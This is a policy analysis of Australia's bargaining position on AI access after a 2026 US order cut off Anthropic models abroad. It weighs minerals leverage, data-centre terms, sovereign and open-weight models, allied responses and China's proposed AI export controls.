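Australia has more control over its agreements with data-centre operators, because the operators need its planning approvals and grid connections. Microsoft was the first large cloud company to sign a memorandum that follows the government's published expectations for data centres. Those expectations do not yet cover how much computing power an operator must provide to Australians, whether it must keep providing it, or at what price. Merchant would add all three to the mandatory standards for sensitive government and commercial users.

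The parliamentary committee's November report similarly proposes reserving some computing capacity for domestic use. If the government reserved 5% of a site like the one Anthropic is leasing, Australian users would have priority access to about 108 megawatts. In a chip shortage, an Australian hospital would not have to wait behind a large American customer. The government should decide on this soon, since it will have less bargaining power once companies have their approvals.

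### What Australia has to offer

Merchant looks for things that the AI supply chain needs, that engineers cannot design out, and that few other countries can supply. Minerals come closest, and Merchant measures Australia's share of the supply expected from outside China:

- 68% of neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in magnets, by 2030
- about 40% of dysprosium and terbium, also by 2030
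- 32% of gallium by 2028–29, or 55% if Alcoa adds a second plant at its Pinjarra refinery
- about 14% of lithium by 2030, compared with 62% for Chile and Argentina together

These projections assume that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity. The gallium figure includes 100 tonnes a year from the Wagerup plant, but the plant's first phase will produce only 60. At 60 tonnes, Australia's share would be about 22% if the other countries' plants all met their targets. Pinjarra also depends on state and federal approval for Alcoa's Huntly mine. Gallium is more important to defence equipment than to AI chips, so the Pentagon may give Australia more credit for it than the Commerce Department does.

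Australia is less unusual as a place for data centres. Merchant counts US$16.5 billion in commitments there from large American cloud companies, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. Merchant therefore wants Australia to host training, which requires more trust. Canada is the closest competitor.

The third asset is security testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year, while Britain's has £66 million, nearly 18 times as much. Merchant therefore wants the Australian institute to concentrate on national security and lead joint Five Eyes tests of other countries' open models. The institute could draw on ASD, which is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand its cyber capabilities. The government has since moved away from that proposal and plans to have the institute carry out the evaluations required by its new safety law. Testing would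 also give Australia earlier warning of a problem, but it would not exempt the country from an order, as Britain's institute found in June.

### Whether an ally should threaten to withhold

Merchant argues that Australia should make itself indispensable and never threaten to withhold what it supplies. Such a threat might benefit a country that hedges between Washington and Beijing, but Merchant calls the idea "incoherent" for a close ally. Australian minerals are valuable to the United States partly because Australia is a reliable supplier, and a threat would lead American buyers to look for another one. Merchant points out that Australia got advanced American defence technology by hosting US forces and sharing intelligence over decades, without threatening to stop.

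If Australia would never withhold its gallium, the United States can cut off Australia's access to a model and still get the gallium. Merchant replies that joint projects and public agreements would make a cutoff embarrassing and expensive. Those consequences might matter if officials had time to consider them, but in June officials acted within a day. Australia got no exception, even though it hosts the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap.

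Other countries' experience doesn't settle whether leverage secures access. The Netherlands is indispensable to chipmaking because of ASML, yet Washington has pressured it as well as negotiated with it. China restricted mineral exports and reportedly got American chips in return, so threats can work. But unlike China, Australia relies on the United States for submarines, intelligence and its best AI, so it would have far more to lose if Washington retaliated.

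Merchant's own plan includes a mild form of withholding, since an operator that refused the access terms could lose its planning approval. This is more credible than a minerals embargo because the conditions would be public, apply to future projects, and target companies instead of the alliance. Merchant is probably right that Australia gains more by being useful than by making threats, but Australia has to get its terms in writing before it delivers the mines and data centres.

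### The case for Australian models

The best argument for Australian models is that no foreign government or company could switch them off. Open-weight models have that advantage too, but Australia would have no say in how their developers trained them. A country that trains its own models can choose the data, look for hidden flaws at every stage, and keep the experts who know how to make the next one. Many jobs, such as sorting documents or translating intercepted messages, don't need the best model, so one that is a year behind the frontier would still be useful in a war if better foreign models stopped working.

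The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering told an inquiry in September that sovereign AI capability should be a national priority (ATSE (2026)). The most detailed plan, according to Merchant, would spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" that develop AI in Australia. That is up to A$1 billion a year, about the same as the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber expansion, so Australia could afford it.

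A$5 billion would not be enough to develop a frontier model. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training a single frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. Merchant cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for frontier development, which presumably covers much more than one training run, including data centres, staff and research. Even if A$5 billion covered several training runs, a company that pays for a successful run has usually paid for years of research before it, and needs a better model within months.

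Merchant thinks a weaker domestic model would meet no strategic need. While Australia has access to frontier models, importing them is cheaper, and if it loses access, a weaker model is no substitute against an opponent with a better one. France and Canada have backed Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant says both companies are falling further behind and turning to business services. Some Australians would rather bet on a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power. Merchant replies that such a method would probably also work better with more chips and money, and that it might arrive too late.

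The argument about opponents is convincing for cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. It is less convincing for routine military and government work during a cutoff. To be worth building for that work, an Australian model would have to be better than the open-weight models already available. Australia could train an open-weight model further on its own data for a small fraction of A$5 billion. It would gain many of the same skills and could keep using the resulting model whatever the original developer did.

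A closed American model is harder to adapt safely. The Lowy Institute imagines one that has learned from years of intelligence marked for Australian eyes only. Australia's secrecy rules cover the original files, but they don't determine who controls the abilities the model gained from them. If an American company hosted the model, a US order could cut off Australia's access to those abilities.

### Open-weight models and other middle powers

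Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against a US order, as long as users prepare in advance. A bank, for example, would have to download the model, test it on its own work, and buy or rent enough chips to run it. Chips in its own building would be safer than ones rented from an American cloud company. Government agencies would want a model from outside China for sensitive work, which limits their options because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models.

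The Strategist recommends that Australia work with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada in case the United States becomes more restrictive. Together they could pay for models and data centres that none could justify alone, and keep more than one supplier in business. Reaching the frontier would still be difficult. If five countries each spent A$5 billion, the total would be less than 5% of the US$500 billion estimate, and they would still need American-designed chips.

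These countries may achieve more by bargaining together. According to the United States Studies Centre, Britain is reportedly already lobbying Washington for a list of approved countries that would get future models. Leaders also discussed access on the sidelines of the last G7 summit. Australia could ask for the same list. A joint request would have almost no downside, and the US government would find it harder to refuse several allies than one.

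## What the controls mean for third countries

The countries that might ask Washington for access alongside Australia face different chip controls. New Zealand, Canada, Singapore and Malaysia all lost access to the same models in June 2026. New Zealand and Canada can still buy American chips without a licence, but Singaporean and Malaysian companies have needed one since November.

American controls can also reach these countries through deals with Australia. Suppose New Zealand's navy wants the underwater drone software that the company in Adelaide wrote with its partner in Connecticut. Even if Australia is willing to allow the sale, New Zealand would also have to wait for the State Department's approval if the software contains American technical data. It might reasonably choose a slightly worse European system that needs only one government's approval.

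Washington also pressures other countries over Chinese suppliers. BIS's 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips applied everywhere, so a Malaysian data centre that installed them took the same legal risk as an Australian one. This pressure may extend to Chinese models next. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in August that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly questioned whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", and that Beijing was pushing back against US threats of restrictions.

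Chip licences may change where companies build. A Malaysian operator needs a US licence to import chips, while an Australian operator in Sydney ordinarily doesn't, and a data centre loses money each month it sits empty while its operator waits for a licence. But the November rule generally exempts American cloud companies, so it may move more business from Malaysian operators to American ones than from Malaysia to Australia. The rule is only weeks old, so nobody has useful figures on its effects yet.

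### The report that Washington refused its G7 allies

In June several outlets, relying on very few sources, reported that the United States had refused to exempt its G7 allies from the order against Anthropic. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the American conservative outlet Human Events, credited a New York Post story of 16 June, in which an unnamed official called an exemption for another country "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* took a similar claim from the Telegraph, which quoted one source saying that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. By 19 June, DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) was reporting the rejection of a British request as fact. No named American official appears to have confirmed the refusal.

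Meanwhile, the allies were discussing access with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. Diplomats told Reuters that several countries had raised a "trusted partners" plan with him around the G7 summit's opening dinner on 15 June. The partners could have been countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* by Rose, Rinke and Payne. The Financial Times had reported the plan first. A White House official would say only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies".

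Later events fit the anonymous accounts. Lutnick's list of 26 June contained only American institutions, and Fable 5 became available again to everyone at once, much as the officials in City AM's story had predicted. The refusal was probably real, but it seems to have been a response to a request during a week of hurried talks, and there is no evidence that officials decided to exclude allies permanently.

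### Reactions in Europe, Canada and Britain

France reacted fastest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool based on models from Mistral, a Paris company. He also said that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French firm, ChapsVision, to replace the American software company Palantir. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", he said, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still fully in effect. Governments take longer than four days to choose a new supplier for an intelligence agency, so Lecornu probably already had these plans and used the shutdown as an occasion to announce them.

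President Macron wanted France to have access to American AI models without depending on them. On 17 June he warned that France would not buy them "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". The same day he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives about getting those models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). France has some reason to pursue both aims, because Mistral can supply an office assistant for French civil servants but has nothing comparable to Mythos for finding flaws in a bank's software.

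Europe would need much more computing power to close that gap. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, said Europe controlled less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Mistral was in talks to nearly double its valuation to €20 billion, but Bloomberg reported the talks before the order, so they are not evidence that the shutdown attracted investment.

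Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more mildly than the French. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". Canada's government had confirmed its membership of Project Glasswing less than two weeks earlier. The Canadian developer Cohere, which had recently bought the struggling German firm Aleph Alpha, reported a "huge" amount of interest after the order, though it had an obvious commercial reason to say so and interest does not always lead to sales.

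Britain had more to lose because its access depended on testing models for American companies. In June its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the shutdown showed that the country needed greater "sovereign AI capability". In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain why, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

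If the report is right, it weakens the argument that an ally can secure access by being useful. Britain's institute had more money and experience than any other ally's, including Australia's, and it still missed a release. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, turned away in June, did get a model that month, but it was the older Mythos 5.

British companies have started to treat the risk of losing an AI model like any other supplier failure. Security specialists in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* advise them to plan for it as they would for the loss of a cloud provider. One specialist, Chris Newton-Smith, said few companies had tested what would happen, because until recently they had little reason to.

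### Close allies outside AUKUS

The table compares eight countries. Its entries on Mythos Preview come from statements by two governments and from a list of countries in Glasswing that the Financial Times published and Anthropic would not confirm.

| Country | US licence for a local company's advanced chips | Access to Mythos Preview in June | What it can offer the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
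| New Zealand | Not ordinarily | Government cyber agency | Intelligence cooperation |
| Canada | Not ordinarily | Government cyber agency | Minerals, electricity and data-centre sites |
| Japan | Not ordinarily | Some organisations, reportedly | Chipmaking tools |
| South Korea | Not ordinarily | Some organisations, reportedly | Memory chips |
| India | Not ordinarily | Some organisations, reportedly | Engineers and a very large market |
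| Singapore | Yes | Not on the reported list | Checks on trade through its port |
| Malaysia | Yes | Not on the reported list | Data-centre sites |
| Indonesia | Yes | Not on the reported list | Nickel and a large market |

Of the third countries, New Zealand is the most like Australia, but it has less to bargain with. No New Zealand organisation was in the first group of Glasswing members. The country's National Cyber Security Centre joined in June, and a deputy director-general, Catriona Robinson, said it would use Mythos for cyber defence, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore*. That helps protect government systems but gives ordinary New Zealand exporters nothing they can use on their own code.

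B2B News' *The kill switch is real* complained that New Zealand's cyber defence agency now relied on access that a foreign government could revoke "in an afternoon". Green MP Francisco Hernandez called the country "vulnerable" without control over the models it uses (interest.co.nz, *NZ 'vulnerable' without control over AI models it uses*). New Zealand could hardly afford its own frontier model if Australia can't, so its realistic choices are using open-weight models and joining any arrangement that Australia negotiates. Australia would lose little by asking for terms that cover both countries.

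Japan and South Korea have much stronger bargaining positions in theory, because American AI chips depend on Korean memory and Japanese manufacturing tools. Earlier in 2026, Carney proposed that Canada, Britain and European countries join with both to share computing resources and use their companies' places in the supply chain as leverage. This contradicts Merchant's advice that a close ally should never threaten to withhold what it supplies.

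The threat would be hard to carry out. A Korean company that stopped selling memory to Nvidia would lose one of its best customers, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. Neither country got an exemption in June, although both had this leverage and may never have tried to use it. Sharing computing power is the more practical half of Carney's proposal because it requires no threats and would keep working during an American cutoff.

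### Countries that deal with both powers

Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, a local company connected with spying allegations involving Nvidia. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had asked the United States for information and that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to AAP's *Closer AI ties with Singapore despite Nvidia spy probe* (2026). Washington expects Singapore to stop chips from reaching China, which is difficult if American investigators withhold some of the evidence, even for good reasons.

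Wong spoke in Canberra on 24 November 2026, where he and Anthony Albanese signed a joint statement on AI. They agreed to cooperate to develop AI safely, help shape regional and global rules, and keep AI under human control. Australia and Singapore had already consulted extensively. They have had an AI memorandum since March 2020, and later replaced the original with the Australian Department of Industry's *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore*. Their senior officials held a first Cyber and Digital Dialogue on 30 July 2026. Cyber Daily's *AI and cyber security key talking points at recent talks* (2026) describes a renewed cyber security agreement that provides for joint exercises and shared information.

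The published accounts of the AI statement do not mention computing power, models or money. The prime ministers signed a more practical agreement the same day. In July, during an oil crisis, Australia and Singapore had agreed to keep fuel and gas moving between them in a disruption, and they now extended the arrangement to essential supplies including food, medicines and medical goods, according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026). They could have made a similar agreement for AI, with each promising, for example, to let the other's hospitals rent spare chips if a cable broke or an American supplier withdrew. This would be more useful than another dialogue, although the chips would still be American and re-export rules would still apply.

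India belongs to Pax Silica but has not aligned itself with Washington on access to AI models. At the G7 summit its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. In November 2025 he, Albanese and Carney announced the Australia-Canada-India Technology and Innovation Partnership. Their joint statement covered clean energy, critical minerals and the wide adoption of AI, and asked officials to meet in early 2026. It did not give any of the three countries a right to the others' models or chips.

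The partnership with India and Canada has more potential than the one with Singapore because the members have different strengths. Canada has a model developer, India has engineers and large data-centre investments, and Australia has minerals and land. A joint project to adapt an open-weight model for government work would suit all three and would cost far less than training a new one. So far, the three countries have only agreed to talk. None of these arrangements would have kept Australian users online on 13 June.

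Australia has no comparable AI partnership with Malaysia or Indonesia, but it is courting both through ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Albanese announced a package of digital cooperation at the ASEAN summit in November. AAP's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reported that Australia would promote its AI safety standards in the region while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China. The Malaysian and Indonesian governments may find those two aims hard to separate. Malaysia needs a licence to buy American chips and Australia doesn't, so a Malaysian official could fairly ask why Australia is recommending rules to Malaysia.

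Malaysia also has a direct financial interest in Chinese customers. If BIS refuses a licence for a data centre that serves many of them, the operator must either do without the chips or give up those customers.

### Protests against a Pax Silica hub

Joining an American supply chain can also be unpopular at home. As part of Pax Silica, the Philippine government has agreed to develop a manufacturing and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, that would cover about 3,000 football fields. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have joined protests, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws partly on the New York Times.

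Farmers, students and activists say the hub would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 120,000 households using 750 litres each. The protesters therefore have objections beyond dislike of the United States, and better terms, such as recycled water and a new site for the most disputed part, might address some of them.

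Australia could face a similar dispute, because it also wants very large data centres. The Philippines is less able than Australia to make operators pay for their power and grid connections, because it has fewer other offers and the US government has little reason to press operators on its behalf.

### Pacific island states

Australia supplies Pacific countries with internet connections more than with cloud or AI services. It paid for most of the Coral Sea Cable, which runs from Sydney to Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands. The large American cloud companies have their nearest data centres in Australia and New Zealand, so a ministry in Port Moresby that rents cloud services will often use computers in Sydney, but its contract is with Microsoft or Amazon. There appears to be no publicly known Australian programme that gives Pacific governments access to a frontier model.

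Whether Australia could provide such access depends on what it shares. Suppose Fiji asks for help in protecting its tax system.

Australia could give Fiji an open-weight model without US permission, because the EAR don't cover published weights. Australia could also pay for the chips to run it. The EAR do cover those, but Fiji isn't among the destinations for which BIS requires a licence. Neither is Solomon Islands, but it signed a security agreement with China in 2022, so an Australian exporter would have to be careful about who would use the chips.

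ASD could not let Fijian officials log in to Mythos without permission. Anthropic chooses each member of Glasswing and coordinates further access with the US government, so Australia would in practice have to ask both. It might get a quicker answer by asking whether ASD may scan the Fijian tax system itself and pass on the results, because no Fijian official would then use the model. This would still depend on the programme's terms.

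If Australia held a copy of a closed model in a classified facility, sending it to Fiji would be a re-export. The published US rules would ordinarily allow this, but the developer would have to agree, and the US Commerce Department could forbid it immediately with an is-informed letter. A Fiji that got the model through Australia would need permission from both Australia and the United States, so some Pacific governments might prefer to deal with the United States directly.

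### Whether refusals drive countries to Chinese models

Six days after the June order, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now compete on reliability as well as low prices. Featherless.ai tried this at once, offering GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and linking the timing to the controls on Fable 5, according to Tarre (2026) in *Featherless.ai & Z.ai launch GLM 5.2 access worldwide*. The offer shows that one seller thought the argument would work on customers, but not how many it persuaded.

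Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* makes the related point that the order undercut Washington's own plan to spread American AI abroad. A buyer in Jakarta who hears an American official promote a full-stack AI package will remember the June order. This account of how trust suffers is persuasive, but it is a prediction about what buyers will do.

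Adoption figures suggest that Chinese models were spreading well before anyone lost access to an American one. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who like to compare prices, so the share among all businesses was certainly lower. But the users behind this growth chose Chinese models when they could have picked American ones on the same service.

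Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese AI models in Asia. CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026) found that their lower cost attracted companies across the region, although experts warned businesses to consider more than price. Quality in local languages matters too. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and nobody had cut off access to either company's models.

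American companies are the best evidence against the claim. In November 2026 The Record, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reported on a congressional study that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users of Chinese models. According to the study, such models were cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. American firms lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June along with everyone else, but the order was aimed at foreigners, so fear of another one does not explain why American firms chose Chinese models.

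Governments that were angry about the events of June mostly turned to domestic AI developers. France promoted Mistral, Canadians talked about Cohere, and British ministers wanted British AI. A refusal by Washington probably influences a government looking for independence more than a company looking for a cheap coding assistant.

A proper test would compare how fast Chinese models gained share inside and outside the United States after 12 June. If their share had grown at the same rate in Germany as in Texas, price would be a better explanation than fear. No such comparison appears to exist. The study of GitHub forks by Jin and colleagues comes closest, but it did not separate countries that had lost access from those that hadn't. The evidence so far supports only the modest claim that refusals give Chinese developers a useful sales argument and add somewhat to a shift that was already happening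 for other reasons.

### How good the Chinese alternative is

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that China was roughly six months behind the American frontier, and the gap is still a matter of months. This gap hardly matters for translating documents or writing ordinary software. The economist Diana Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US* (2026) that, for Asia, using AI widely may matter more than having the most capable new model.

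A country trying to find flaws before an attacker does has less time to act. If a Chinese developer matches Mythos Preview within the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic forecast in June for its competitors, and publishes the weights, countries outside Glasswing could download a model with that ability by mid-2027. Chatham House has argued for similar reasons that tighter restrictions will not fully prevent valuable technology from spreading.

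Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses, especially open models, which carry relatively little risk. But he thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make Washington hesitate.

The back-up also needs hardware. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Each takes one byte in the compact format that Featherless.ai uses, so the weights fill 744 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten of them just to hold the weights. A bank in Sydney can buy those chips freely, but a Malaysian bank would ordinarily need an American licence to import them, or would have to rent them from someone who already has them.

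American chip controls may also slow the release of new Chinese models. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Kimi model is six months behind the frontier at release, lengthening the interval between releases from six months to 12 would increase the furthest that users fall behind from 12 months to 18. Much of that overseas computing power is in third countries, so a licence that BIS refuses to a data centre in Southeast Asia could weaken a model that a hospital in the same region relies on.

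### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

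The Chinese draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Malaysian bank could keep sending requests to a model in China, but the developer would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model for the bank in Kuala Lumpur. Commerce's June letter did nearly the reverse, since it cut off people who were using a model over the internet.

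Thorbecke had called Chinese developers more reliable in June, but wrote in October that Beijing was "making clear that it can" shut off the outflow, though it was not doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026). The warning applies to the next model, since copies users already have would keep working. Exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

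China would find it hard to use open-weight models against a particular country the way it has used gallium. Once a developer publishes its weights, someone in Canberra can download them as easily as someone in Jakarta. To punish one country, Beijing would have to stop releasing the models to everyone, and lose the influence that made them worth giving away. It could target countries much more precisely with closed models, by licensing their installation in some places and refusing it in others, as Washington does with chips.
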